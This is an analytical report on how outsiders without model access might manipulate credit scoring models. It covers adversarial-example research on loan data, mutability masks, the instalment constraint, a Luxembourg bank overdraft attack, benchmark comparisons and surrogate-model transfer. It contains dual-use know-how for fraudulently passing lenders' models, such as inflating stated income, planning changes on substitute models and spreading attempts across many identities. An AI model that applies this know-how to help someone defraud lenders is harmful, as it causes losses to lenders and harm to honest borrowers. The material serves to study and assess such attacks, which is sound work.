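# Manipulating credit scoring models from outside, without access to the model

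## How credit decisions are made and what an outsider can see

A credit scoring model is a formula or program that uses data about an applicant to estimate the chance that they will default on a loan. The lender bases its decision on the model's output, usually by setting a cutoff score that applicants must reach for approval. Banks, card issuers and online lenders build these models themselves or buy them, and credit bureaus, which collect borrowers' payment records, sell ready-made scores.

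People try to change their credit scores because money depends on them. Some do this legitimately, such as by paying down a card before applying for a mortgage, while others commit fraud by lying about their income. Almost none of them have seen the model. Details of bureau scores are mostly confidential, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) manual for bank examiners. Vendors sometimes withhold key formulas even from the banks that buy their models. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) describes deliberate manipulation of inputs as a growing and neglected weakness of credit scoring. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use of AI.

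### From application form to decision

Take an applicant who has 640 points at a lender whose cutoff is 660. The lender's model is hidden. It adds 1 point for every $1,000 of annual income and removes 1 point for every percentage point of the applicant's credit limit that is in use. Other features count too, but if they stay as they are, then

new score = 640 + (change in annual income ÷ 1,000) − (change in percentage of limit in use).

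The applicant is 20 points short. Any of three changes would close the gap: $20,000 more income, using 20 percentage points less of the credit limit, or $10,000 more income combined with using 10 percentage points less of the limit. The numbers are invented, but US regulators' 2001 guidance did treat scores of 660 or below on the widely used FICO scale as a sign of subprime lending.

The application form typically asks for income, time in the current job, time at the current address and whether the applicant rents or owns. *Credit Card Lending* (2021), a handbook from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the US, lists several sources a card issuer may use for income, including the applicant's own statement, the bank's recent records, outside firms that aggregate account data, and a statistical model that estimates it. An applicant cannot know whether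 the lender will use the income figure entered on the form.

The lender then pulls the applicant's credit bureau file, which most banks do automatically. Bureau scores draw on past payment performance, current debt and how heavily the borrower uses it, the length of the credit history, recent attempts to get new credit, and the types of credit available. Other lenders supply these data, usually once a month, and what they leave out can change the score. Suppose the 640-point applicant owes $6,000 on a card with a $10,000 limit, or 60 percent of the limit. If the card company doesn't report the limit, the FDIC notes, a scoring model might substitute the highest balance the account ever had. If that was $7,500, the same debt counts as 80 percent, and the score drops to 620 even though the applicant has done nothing.

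For existing customers, the model also uses the bank's own data on payments and balances. The classic model is a scorecard, a table that assigns points to each answer and each entry in the file, and the total is the score. Modellers set the points by comparing past borrowers. According to the FDIC, a normal sample includes at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants. Modellers have to infer how the rejected applicants would have behaved, since nobody lent to them. Most scoring models still use regression or decision trees, though the OCC reports that some banks have moved to gradient boosting (many small decision trees added together) or neural networks.

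A single lender may also run several models at once. The OCC describes a card issuer with seven: one for people with little credit history, three for people with past delinquencies, and three for people with long, clean records. This makes it harder to learn the rule from a friend's experience, because the same income may affect the score quite differently for a friend with twenty years of credit history than for an applicant with two.

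Credit models are not very good at sorting people compared with models for other machine-learning tasks. The usual measure is ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random repayer; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2023) trained three kinds of neural network on the Lending Club loan data (LCLD), a public dataset from a US online lender, and reported AUCs between 0.714 and 0.719. The same designs scored at least 0.97 at detecting phishing links and botnet traffic. The LCLD loans chosen for the attacks had all ended in default, but the normally trained models classified only 67 to 71 percent of them correctly. Roughly three in ten of these bad loans therefore passed as good ones without any manipulation, and claims about how many applicants an attack gets through need to be compared with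 that baseline.

Lenders compare the model's score with a cutoff, which is seldom a single number. The OCC says that most large retail lenders automatically approve high scores and reject low ones, and send borderline cases to underwriters. A score of 640 against a cutoff of 660 could easily be borderline. Other lenders combine two scores. In the OCC's worked example, borrowers with an application score of 180 to 199 and a bureau score of 700 to 749 fall behind on payments 6 percent of the time, while borrowers with a higher application score, 200 to 219, but a bureau score under 600 do so 11 percent of the time. A lender using that table would sensibly prefer the first group, despite its lower application scores. Lenders also move the cutoff when losses drift from target, which the FDIC calls one of the most common and easiest adjustments.

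The remaining checks test whether the application is genuine and whether the applicant can afford the credit. The FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007) lists what a lender's records typically contain: the signed application, the borrower's verified identity, and evidence of financial capacity. Many lenders run a separate model to detect fraudulent applications. US card issuers must also consider whether the applicant can make the minimum payments, which most do last. The order varies by lender, but a false figure that lifts the score past 660 still has to get past the fraud model and perhaps a human reader.

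### Who tries to move the score

The applicant has the most obvious interest in the score. Besides approval, an applicant may want a lower interest rate or a higher limit, which many lenders set by score. Applicants usually have one file, apply rarely, and have to repay the debt if they succeed.

A broker brings borrowers to lenders and typically earns a commission when a loan goes through, so the broker has a reason to want many approvals and little reason to worry about repayment years later. Brokers also see many decisions by the same lender, which no single applicant does. Credit repair firms charge customers to get damaging entries removed from a bureau file, so they want a higher score that the customer can see, whichever lender ends up using it.

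Fraud groups want to borrow money without paying it back. They can be patient and spread their attempts over many identities. In a "bust-out", a borrower builds up a good payment record, draws every credit line to its limit and disappears. The OCC mentions models that lenders use specifically to predict this. Finally, somebody may want to damage another person's file, such as a former partner's, so that the victim's score falls and lenders refuse them credit.

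None of these parties needs to break into a computer. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, observes that adversaries in finance often work through legitimate channels, by shaping the inputs a system expects. Application forms and disputes sent to credit bureaus are two such channels.

### Adversarial examples

Machine-learning researchers study this kind of manipulation under the name of adversarial examples: inputs that someone alters on purpose so that a model decides differently. In the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), the altered input also stays similar to the original. The early work concerned images, where an attacker adds noise too faint for a person to notice. Simonetto and colleagues adapt the definition to tables of data. Let x be a record whose true class is y, let δ be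 the change, and let h be the class that the model assigns. The change succeeds if

h(x + δ) ≠ y, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and x + δ ∈ X_Ω.

The first condition requires a wrong decision. The second limits the size of the change to at most ε. The third requires the altered record to satisfy every domain constraint, or rule that genuine records obey. For example, an applicant cannot have more open accounts than total accounts.

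The first condition assumes that the true class is still y after the change. This is a safe assumption for photographs, because a cat with a little noise added is still a cat, but it can fail in credit. An applicant who overstates income by $20,000 is just as likely to default as before, while one who reaches the same 660 points by repaying $2,000 of a $6,000 balance may have become a safer borrower. Only the false income is an adversarial example in the strict sense. Experiments on loan data cannot separate the two cases, because they alter numbers in a table and assume that the borrower has not changed.

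### Four levels of access

How much an outsider can manipulate a credit score depends a good deal on what they know about the model. The table shows four levels of knowledge and what each would mean for the 640-point applicant.

| Level of access | What the party holds | Usual name in research | What the applicant would know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full access | Parameters, code and training data | White-box | Both weights and the cutoff |
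| Unlimited queries | Answers to any number of test inputs | Black-box | Both weights, after a few tests |
| Surrogate only | A substitute model trained on other data | Transfer, "blind" or "no-box" | Estimates of the weights, of uncertain accuracy |
| Public information only | Published guidance and general knowledge | No settled name | That income helps and heavy card use hurts |

This report considers outsiders without access, meaning those who can neither submit test inputs to the model nor see its parameters, code or training data. They can rely only on a surrogate model or public information.

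In research on attacks, a "black-box" attacker can usually query the model. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) defines a black-box attacker as one who sees the model's output for any query sent to it. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) counts both transfer attacks and query attacks as black-box, and limits the number of tests a query attacker can run. NIST refers to minimal or even no knowledge of the system, but names query access as the capability that black-box evasion relies on. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, instead equates the term with complete opacity. A headline about a "black-box attack on credit scoring" may therefore describe someone who could put thousands of test applicants through the model.

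Researchers have coined other terms for attacks that don't query the model. *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017) calls an attacker "blind" if they have some labelled data resembling the target's but no contact with the target. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) uses "no-box" for an attacker who has no access to queries, parameters or training data. In *SoK* (2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, Suya, Suri and colleagues first divide attacks by whether the attacker can query the model interactively. They regard attacks without such queries as the hardest setting because the attacker gets no feedback.

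For credit data, Simonetto and colleagues give the most detailed breakdown of attacker access. They test an attacker with full access, an attacker with queries, and three attackers who must build a surrogate from the target's whole training set, from a tenth of it, or from separate data with the same distribution. They test each of the five with and without knowledge of the domain constraints, which makes ten scenarios. Only the attacker with separate data is strictly an outsider without access, since the others hold some of the lender's own records. Having data "with the same distribution" means having records of borrowers like the lender's, described by the same features, whereas a real outsider is more likely to have old records from a different company. Suya and colleagues point out that researchers have done little work on attackers with plenty of data that only partly resembles the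 target's, although this is perhaps the most realistic case.

An outsider may also be unaware of some of the model's features, because lenders often compute new ones from the raw application before running the model. NIST names finance as one of the fields where knowledge of the feature representation matters for this reason.

### What unlimited queries would give

A query attack submits many test inputs and learns from the answers. If the hidden model returned scores, the 640-point applicant could work out the rule in minutes: submit the same record with $1,000 more income, read off 641, then do likewise with the card balance. The general version in *Random Logit Scaling* estimates the direction in which to push an input x as

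g(x) = [J(f(x + μu)) − J(f(x))] ÷ μ × u,

where f is the model, J measures progress towards the attacker's goal, u is a random direction and μ is a small step. Repeating this with fresh directions recovers roughly what someone with full access could calculate directly.

An attacker who sees only "approved" or "refused" has a slightly harder job. If they know that an application would be refused with no extra income and approved with $64,000 more, they can test $32,000, then $16,000 if that is approved or $48,000 if it is refused. Continuing to halve the range narrows the required increase to within $1,000 after six answers.

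*Boundary on the Table* (Kazoom, Ratzabi and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack based on this principle. The attack first ranks the features with SHAP, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a given prediction. It changes influential features by growing amounts until the decision flips. It then repeatedly halves the distance between the last unflipped record and the first flipped one until it finds the boundary. Finally, it moves features back towards their original values as far as it can while keeping the decision flipped. The researchers allowed at most ten iterations. On a dataset of credit card approvals, the attack succeeded in 95.7 to 100 percent of cases across eight models, including logistic regression, random forests and two versions of a language model. An earlier black-box attack on the same dataset succeeded in 32 to 86 percent of cases, depending on the model.

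The 100 percent figure comes from a language model that had no special training for the task and classified only 53 percent of applicants correctly before the attack, so it was easy to fool. On the other seven models, the attack used its full ten iterations on average. Each iteration can involve many queries, since the refinement stage alone can require several for every feature, and the paper's query count leaves out any needed for the SHAP ranking. The paper's constraints cover allowed ranges, whole numbers and valid categories, but they don't separate the features an applicant controls from those that only a bureau or a bank can change. Even with these limits, the results support the conclusion that someone who can test a credit model freely, and see only its decisions, can usually find a way past it.

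### Why a real application is a poor query

Anyone can apply for a loan, so in a sense everyone has query access, but the number of queries is a problem because a person might apply for credit only a few times a year. In one of their comparisons on images, Suya and colleagues set a limit of 100,000 queries, and they describe methods that often need fewer than 100 as highly successful. On LCLD, the smallest search that Simonetto and colleagues tried made 2,500 calls to the model and cut one network's accuracy from 68 percent to under 2 percent.

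Each attempt also affects what the applicant is trying to measure. The lender pulls a bureau report, and bureau scores take recent attempts to get credit into account, so the second application may start from a lower score than the first. Scoring companies reduce this effect by usually counting inquiries made within a short period as one, so that people can shop around for a rate. But the lender still keeps each application, with a signature and a verified identity attached. If an applicant's stated income rises by $10,000 from one month to the next, someone can compare the two applications.

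A research model returns a score when tested, or at least an immediate and consistent label, whereas a real refusal comes with a few reasons, which may point to a feature without giving its weight. Suppose the 640-point applicant is refused, finds extra work worth $10,000 a year, and applies again with 650 points. The lender refuses again. The second refusal doesn't show whether the applicant was one point short or a hundred, or whether income mattered at all. The decisions are also noisy, because an underwriter may have decided the borderline case, or the lender may have raised its cutoff between the two applications. An approval reveals more, since the interest rate and credit limit often reflect the score.

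A single applicant who only wants a loan has no reason to keep testing the model once approved. Brokers and fraud groups can learn more because they can apply what they learn from one case to the next. A group with two hundred identities can collect two hundred decisions, each on a different credit file.

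## Which inputs can be changed and which changes yield a valid record

An outsider who has guessed what a model rewards still has to change the record that the model scores. The applicant with 640 points can type a higher income into a form, but has to repay debt to lower the share of their credit limit in use.

Some changes also produce impossible records, because many of the numbers in a loan record are related by arithmetic and changing one alone can make them inconsistent. When researchers began checking for this, they found that some attacks that had looked very successful had not produced a single usable record.

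### Who controls each input

Credit features fall roughly into four groups.

| Where the feature comes from | Examples | How an outsider can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated by the applicant | Income, amount requested, term, purpose of the loan | By writing something else on the form |
| Built up by behaviour | Card balances, payment record, recent applications | By repaying, borrowing or waiting |
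| Held by a bureau | Number of accounts, bankruptcies, length of credit history | Mainly by disputing an entry |
| Computed by the lender | Interest rate, internal risk grade, instalment | Only through the other inputs |

A feature is mutable if an outsider can change it and immutable otherwise. Some features depend on more than one source. A card balance results from the applicant's behaviour, but the lender usually reads it from the bureau file. The debt-to-income ratio can combine behaviour, bureau data and the applicant's own statements, because the lender divides debts from the bureau file by an income that the applicant may have stated. An applicant who pays $1,000 a month on debts can lower the ratio from 25 to 20 percent, without reducing those payments, by reporting a monthly income of $5,000 instead of $4,000. The false statement has no effect if the lender takes income from its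 own account records.

Researchers disagree about which inputs can be changed, even for the same lender. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) describes each Lending Club loan by 28 features and treats the 19 that the company controls as immutable. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, lets a borrower influence the loan amount, income, purpose and term. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, a study from the University of Twente, shares only income and purpose with that list and adds debt-to-income ratio, card balance, share of the card limit in use and zip code.

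The Twente researchers describe the card balance and the share of the credit limit in use as self-reported, but that is doubtful for any lender that pulls a credit bureau file. An applicant can still change both by repaying debt, though that is not necessarily manipulation.

### Masks and constraints

Researchers use a mutability mask to record which features an outsider can change. The mask is a list m, where mᵢ = 1 if the outsider can change feature i and mᵢ = 0 if not. Multiplying each entry of a proposed change δ by the matching entry of m sets the changes the outsider cannot make to zero. Suppose the features are income in thousands of dollars, percentage of the credit limit in use, and interest rate. If the outsider can change only income, m = (1, 0, 0), and a proposed change of (+20, −20, −2) becomes (+20, 0, 0).

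A mask doesn't guarantee that the result makes sense, which is why researchers add domain constraints, the rules that every genuine record obeys. Simonetto and colleagues distinguish four types. Immutability rules do the work of the mask. Boundaries set the lowest and highest values, and type rules require, for example, a whole number or one category from a list. Relationship rules compare features with each other, using ordinary arithmetic and signs such as = and ≤. If Ω is the full set of rules, the changes open to an outsider who starts from record x are

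Δ(x) = {δ : ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, δᵢ = 0 wherever mᵢ = 0, and x + δ satisfies Ω}.

An altered record is valid if it satisfies every constraint in Ω. For LCLD, Simonetto and colleagues wrote ten relationship rules, seven of them non-linear.

An attack can take the rules into account while it runs by adding a penalty for each violation, equal to how far the record is from obeying the rule. A record with 12 open accounts but only 10 accounts in total would get a penalty of 2. Alternatively, the attack can repair the record after each step by overwriting a feature with the value that the other features imply. Simonetto and colleagues noted in the 2023 version of their study that their repair handles only equations with a single feature on one side, and that repairing inequalities remains an open problem.

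### The instalment formula

The best-known relationship rule in loan data sets the monthly instalment. For a loan of P over t months at a monthly interest rate r,

instalment = P × r(1 + r)ᵗ ÷ ((1 + r)ᵗ − 1).

For a loan of 10,000 over 36 months at 1 percent a month, 1.01³⁶ is 1.430769, so the instalment is 143.077 ÷ 0.430769, or 332.14. If an attack lowers the amount to 9,000 because the model gives smaller loans better scores, the instalment should fall to 298.93. Leaving it at 332.14 makes the record invalid, because that instalment would require an interest rate of about 1.62 percent a month. Changing the term also requires a new instalment, which is 222.44 if the original loan is stretched to 60 months at the same rate.

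Any check of this rule must allow for rounding, because real instalments are in whole cents and the formula rarely gives a whole number of cents. *TabularBench* (2024), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, therefore checks its rules within a tolerance.

When an applicant asks for 9,000, the lender's software uses a formula to calculate the instalment. A simulated attack that edits each column separately lets the attacker choose the amount and the instalment independently, which no real applicant can do. A greater risk for a real applicant is that a stated figure contradicts another source, such as an income that doesn't match the payroll.

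Respecting the formula can make an attack much stronger, at least in computer experiments. Simonetto and colleagues tested CAPGD, a new gradient attack, which uses the model's internal calculations to find the direction that changes its output fastest. They counted an invalid record as a failure. Two older gradient attacks lowered the accuracy of the five networks trained on LCLD by at most 0.3 percentage points. CAPGD, which includes a repair step, cut one network's accuracy on defaulted loans from 67.0 to 2.6 percent. Without the repair step, accuracy was 17.9 percent. Of the four datasets in the study, only LCLD showed such a difference. Constraints can also block the attack completely, as they did on a set of network traffic records with 360 rules.

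### A Luxembourg bank's overdraft model

The problem of invalid records was first discovered at a working bank. *Search-Based Adversarial Testing and Improvement of Constrained Credit Scoring Systems* (Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues, 2020) describes an attack on a model that BGL BNP Paribas in Luxembourg used for overdraft requests. The model was a random forest that combined the results of 500 decision trees, and it had processed more than 400,000 requests in 30 months. The bank automatically approved requests that the model classified as safe and sent the rest to an expert, so a bad request that the model accepted would be approved without human review.

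Each request had 46 features, of which 16 could be changed. The other 30 included features the bank controlled and totals built up from past data. The bank kept the exact list confidential.

The researchers first tried a standard attack on decision trees, which uses the trees' structure to alter the record and send it down different branches until the forest's decision changes. It flipped the decision in 75 percent of cases, but none of the altered records were valid. The researchers then adapted the attack to leave immutable features alone, keep values within their bounds and update features that depended on others. This version flipped the decision for 26 percent of a sample of rejected requests and satisfied the constraints for 0.2 percent, but never did both for the same request.

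They had more success with a genetic algorithm, a search method that imitates natural selection. For each rejected request, it created 40 versions with random values in the 16 mutable features. It kept the better versions, combined them in pairs, made further random changes, and repeated this for 10,000 generations. "Better" meant a lower value of

2 × p + distance + 100 × (1 ÷ amount) + 1,000 × penalty,

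where p is the model's estimated probability that rejection is correct, distance is the size of the change, amount is the overdraft requested, and penalty is the average violation of the constraints. The researchers rescaled some of these quantities to make them comparable. The large weight on the penalty drives the search towards valid records first.

For 17.2 percent of 4,000 rejected requests, the search found a valid record that the model approved. Only 8.45 percent also involved an overdraft of more than 1,000 currency units, the minimum the researchers set for a worthwhile attack. When they removed the distance term, the search moved so far from the original requests that it found no valid records. When they removed the amount term, every record was valid and the model approved 18.8 percent, but all the approved overdrafts were too small to meet the minimum.

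Both attacks used far more access than an outsider has. The standard attack used the model's trees directly. The search needed only the model's output probabilities, but it scored up to 400,000 candidate records for a single customer. The full run of 4,000 customers took about 24 days. The search also tended to raise the overdraft to the highest amount the system allowed. This broke no rule, but a bank employee might well have noticed it.

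The 8.45 percent is best read as a lower bound on the share of rejected customers whose requests could have been changed to win approval, since the researchers thought a longer search might find more. It is weak evidence of how many customers could have found such a change themselves. After the researchers retrained the model on examples from the attack, the same search failed on 4,000 new requests.

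### How much the rules of the test matter

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much the treatment of constraints changes the results. They ran CAPGD on the same neural networks, with full access and the same limits on the size of each change, under several protocols:

- Protocol A ignores the constraints.
- Protocol B runs the same attack and discards the invalid records afterwards.
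- Protocol C1 repairs the record after each of the attack's ten steps. On LCLD, this means recalculating the instalment.
- Protocol C2 adds a mutability mask to the repair.

The table gives the number of valid records whose predicted class changed, averaged over three runs. IEEE-CIS contains online card transactions, 3.5 percent of them fraudulent, and Sparkov contains simulated transactions.

| Dataset | Discard afterwards (B) | Repair (C1) | Repair and mask (C2) |
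|---|---|---|---|
| LCLD | 3.7 | 2,071.0 | 2,832.3 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.0 | 93.7 | 4.3 |
| Sparkov | 0.0 | 17.0 | 13.0 |

The attack fooled the LCLD model many times, but it almost always broke a rule such as the instalment formula in doing so. Recalculating the instalment during the attack removed most of the problem. CAPGD includes a repair step for this reason, so the low figure of 3.7 comes from an attack missing one of its main parts and doesn't show that the model was safe.

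The mask had opposite effects on LCLD and IEEE-CIS. Dividing the number of valid flips by the share of flips that were valid gives the total number of flips. On LCLD, the total was about 2,829 without the mask and 2,832 with it, so losing access to the immutable features did not reduce the number of flips. The mask also made every record valid, probably because an attack that cannot change bureau data cannot produce a record with more open accounts than total accounts. On IEEE-CIS, the total fell from about 198 to 4.

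Zeng and colleagues explain this by the overlap between the features that an attacker can change and the features that predict the outcome. The overlap is easy to calculate for a linear model. If feature i has weight wᵢ and can move by at most ε, the largest possible change in the score is

ε × (m₁|w₁| + m₂|w₂| + … + m_d|w_d|).

In the invented lender's model, $1,000 of income and one percentage point of the credit limit are each worth one point. Suppose the applicant can change each by ten of these units. If the mask allows both changes, the score can rise by 20 points to 660, and the lender approves the loan. If the mask freezes the credit limit, the score can reach only 650. Freezing a feature with no weight would make no difference. The LCLD results are consistent with a mask that froze only features the attack didn't need, whereas on IEEE-CIS the mask froze nearly every feature that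 mattered.

This makes it important to know which features the LCLD mask lets the attack change, especially whether they include the interest rate. Lending Club set the rate, and the borrower could not edit it. In the Lending Club data that the Twente researchers used, no other numerical feature had a stronger correlation with repayment. Protocol C1 has no mask, so the attack can lower the rate freely. For C2, Zeng and colleagues state that a borrower cannot edit bureau records or "platform-internal features", which ought to cover the interest rate, but they don't say whether it does. If the rate stayed mutable, part of the 2,832.3 would come from letting borrowers change the lender's assessment of their risk.

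The benchmark's other measure, PR-AUC, cannot show whether a mask helps, because the attack pushes it to about its minimum. PR-AUC summarises how many of the loans a model flags actually default, over all possible cutoffs. In LCLD, where a fifth of borrowers default, random guessing scores about 0.20, and a model that ranked every defaulter as safer than every repayer would score about 0.11. The network scored 0.308 before the attack and 0.105 under A, C1 and C2 alike, so the attack had already reversed the ranking in all three cases.

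The count of flips has another weakness as a measure of credit fraud. It includes any change in the predicted class, so some of the 2,832.3 may be good borrowers whom the model came to treat as defaulters, which no applicant wants. The count also depends on the type of model. Using a query attack without constraints on LCLD, Zeng and colleagues recorded 2,797 flips for the neural network but only 290 for XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting. The attack still lowered XGBoost's PR-AUC to 0.179, slightly worse than guessing.

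### Smaller losses in the Twente study

*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* reports much milder damage on Lending Club loans. The attacks changed only features the researchers had listed as mutable, which exclude the interest rate, the loan amount and the lender's grade. The ROC AUC of logistic regression, a standard statistical model for credit scoring, fell only from 0.904 to 0.862. A neural network fell from 0.901 to 0.873, and a transformer, the type of network behind language models, from 0.905 to 0.868. These figures come from a one-step gradient attack, and a version with 40 small steps had nearly the same effect.

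The mask seems to explain much of this. In a preliminary test with the same limit on the size of changes but every feature free to change, the AUC fell to 0.78 with one step and 0.74 with 40.

AUC understates the effect at the cutoff, however. The attack altered only the records of defaulters, and the share of them that logistic regression caught fell from 75.8 to 65.0 percent. DeepFool, a method that looks for the smallest change that crosses the model's decision boundary, reduced that share to 56.2 percent, even though the AUC stayed higher than under the first attack, at 0.870. DeepFool stops just past the boundary, so the defaulters get through but the model still ranks them below most repayers. The transformer caught only 50.5 percent of defaulters under DeepFool. An applicant who passes the cutoff gains nothing from a higher rank unless it also affects the interest rate or the credit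 limit.

The caps on the size of changes also differed, since both studies set them at 0.1 but in different units. FraudBench's cap is in standard deviations. Given the spread in the Twente data, that would be about $6,200 of annual income, $840 of loan amount or 2.4 percentage points of the card limit in use. The Twente study's cap is a fraction of each input's full range. If the share of the card limit in use runs from 0 to 100 percent, 0.1 means 10 percentage points. For income, the cap depends on where the researchers cut off extreme values. The highest income in the raw data was $8.7 million, and a tenth of that would be too large a lie to be believable.

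| | Zeng and colleagues, LCLD with mask | *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | Not stated whether mutable | Immutable |
| Limit per numerical feature | 0.1 standard deviations | 0.1 of the range (none for DeepFool) |
| Relationship rules | Instalment formula and others | None |
| Direction of the attack | Any change of predicted class | Defaulters towards approval |
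| Main measure | PR-AUC, from 0.308 to 0.105 | ROC AUC, from 0.904 to 0.862 |

The Twente attacks therefore allowed larger changes to each feature, at least for the use of card limits, and still did less harm. But falls in PR-AUC and ROC AUC are not on the same scale, and neither study reports the other's measure for its attacks. Because the Twente attacks had no relationship rules, they could also raise income and set the debt-to-income ratio separately, which real applicants can't do. The researchers acknowledge that their methods don't fully capture what is feasible.

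The starting score of 0.904 is also doubtful, because other researchers' networks stayed below 0.72 on LCLD. Simonetto and colleagues warn that most prepared versions of the Lending Club data in circulation contain a column that reveals whether the borrower repaid. Nobody has shown that this happened in the Twente study, which took some steps to prevent it. If it did, and the column was immutable, the score would stay high whatever applicants claimed about their income.

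The same researchers repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another US online lender, where the models started with a more ordinary AUC of about 0.70. Logistic regression fell from 0.702 to 0.666 under the one-step attack and 0.635 under DeepFool. The neural network fell from 0.698 to 0.588 and 0.545, not far above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. Prosper is probably the better guide to how changes in mutable features can affect a typical credit model, although its dataset is much smaller. The researchers also tried random noise, but all their other attacks relied on the model's internal calculations, which an outsider would have to guess.

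### Company accounts

A business that wants a loan has more control over its inputs than a consumer does, because it prepares the accounts that lenders read, but bookkeeping rules limit what it can change. Total debt has to equal short-term debt plus long-term debt, and a change in one item affects every total that includes it. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, worked with accountants and a lawyer to build these rules into an attack. Most of the changes they allowed came in pairs that kept the accounts consistent, and no basic item could change by more than a set limit of between 5 and 40 percent.

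The simulated company aimed to raise its earnings per share while lowering its M-score, a published formula that combines eight financial ratios to flag possible earnings manipulation. These goals conflict because inflating earnings usually raises the M-score. The test used 979 company-years of accounts from 402 companies with confirmed fraud. An ordinary gradient attack on earnings alone achieved both goals in at most 13 percent of company-years. A new method, which repeatedly gave more weight to whichever goal was further behind, achieved both in 49 percent with the 5 percent limit and 66 percent with the 20 percent limit.

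Any improvement on both goals counted as a success, however small, so altered accounts could succeed even if their M-score stayed above −1.78, the level that suggests manipulation. The researchers also knew the formulas exactly. That is realistic for the M-score, which is public, but a bank's own model for business loans is usually private. In a test closer to that situation, they took accounts altered to target only earnings and the M-score and checked them against a different fraud formula, which the attack had not used. The score from that formula improved in 53 to 56 percent of cases, and the accounts met all three goals in 27 to 37 percent.

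## Planning changes on a substitute model

Raff and colleagues altered company accounts to improve one fraud score, then checked the altered accounts against a second formula. This tested transfer, meaning whether a change planned on one model also works on another. An outsider who wants to get past a hidden credit model depends on transfer. They collect loan data from elsewhere, train a surrogate model on it, search for a change that gets an applicant past the surrogate, and make the same change in a real application. Until the lender decides, they don't know whether the change also works on the hidden model.

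*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018), an overview of research on adversarial examples, describes two ways to build a surrogate. Attackers can train it on their own data, or they can send inputs to the target and train the surrogate to copy the answers. An outsider without access can't query the target, so only the first way is possible. Goodfellow writes that such an attacker "relies somewhat on luck".

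### A change that fails to transfer

Suppose an outsider trains a surrogate to help the 640-point applicant. The surrogate correctly gives the applicant 640 points, uses the cutoff of 660 and subtracts 1 point for each percentage point of the credit limit in use. But it adds 2 points for every $1,000 of income, while the hidden model adds only 1. The surrogate predicts that $10,000 more income will add 20 points, enough to reach the cutoff, so the applicant raises their income by that amount. The hidden model adds only 10 points, and the lender refuses the application at 650.

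For models that add up points, the size of the miss is easy to calculate. If the surrogate gives vᵢ points for one unit of feature i, the hidden model gives wᵢ, and the applicant changes the feature by δᵢ, then

shortfall = (v₁ − w₁)δ₁ + (v₂ − w₂)δ₂ + … + (v_d − w_d)δ_d.

Here the shortfall is (2 − 1) × 10 = 10 points. The surrogate's errors matter only in the features that the applicant changes. If the applicant had instead reduced credit limit use by 20 percentage points, both models would have added 20 points and the plan would have worked, even though the surrogate was wrong about income.

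A search for the smallest sufficient change favours features with large weights in the surrogate, and some of those weights are large only because the surrogate overestimates them. A safety margin helps offset this error. An applicant who aimed for 680 points on the surrogate would add $20,000 of income and reach exactly 660 on the hidden model. But a larger false figure is easier to spot, and the outsider cannot tell how large the margin has to be.

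### How the searches find a valid change

Most surrogates in the research are neural networks or collections of trees, so a simple sum can't show which changes to make. Simonetto and colleagues developed the attacks now commonly used in research on loan data. These attacks need either the model's internal calculations or its answers to thousands of test inputs. Outsiders can get both from a surrogate on their own computer, and the lender sees none of the testing.

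CAPGD (constrained adaptive projected gradient descent) improves a record step by step:

new x = R(Π(x + η × g)).

Here g is the direction that most increases the surrogate's error minus the penalties for breaking domain constraints, and η is the step size. The operation Π cuts the total change back to the permitted limit ε, and R repairs broken constraints where possible, for example by recalculating the instalment. A mutability mask keeps the immutable features fixed. The attack starts with a large step, 2ε. If a periodic check shows that progress has stalled, it halves the step and returns to the best record so far. Each step also keeps part of the previous step's direction. Simonetto and colleagues used ten steps.

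In the invented example, g points towards two units of extra income for every unit less of the credit limit in use, because those are the surrogate's weights. Following g until the surrogate's score reaches 660 would add $8,000 of income and free up 4 percent of the limit. The hidden model would give 8 + 4 = 12 points for these changes, so the applicant would end up with 652, which is slightly better than changing income alone but still too low for approval.

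MOEVA (multi-objective evolutionary adversarial attack) is a genetic algorithm, like the one used to attack the Luxembourg bank's overdraft model. That algorithm combined its goals into one weighted sum, whereas MOEVA keeps three goals separate: a low predicted probability for the true class, a small change to the record, and few broken constraints. In the standard setting, it creates 100 new records in each of 100 generations, so it tests the model 10,000 times for each applicant. It uses only the model's output, so it also works on decision trees, which have no gradient.

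CAA (constrained adaptive attack) combines CAPGD and MOEVA. Simonetto and colleagues run CAPGD on every record first, because it takes little compute, and use MOEVA only on the records where CAPGD failed. An early version of CAA, which included one more gradient attack, took 90 percent less time than MOEVA alone on one LCLD network and 42 percent less on another. If every stage fails, CAA returns the original record.

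The outsider also needs to know the domain constraints. When Simonetto and colleagues withheld them from the simulated attacker, none of the transfer attacks lowered the accuracy of the LCLD models.

### Why models share weaknesses

Researchers first noticed transfer in image classifiers. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) showed that inputs altered to fool one model often fool models of quite different types, including logistic regression and groups of models that vote. The same study used surrogates to attack classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, but it trained them on the services' answers to queries.

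Transfer happens partly because similar data produce similar models. Goodfellow's example is a pair of logistic regressions, each trained on a different set of images to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Their weights look similar, so an alteration that fools one is likely to fool the other. If two lenders' customers default for similar reasons, the lenders' models should also treat income and card use similarly.

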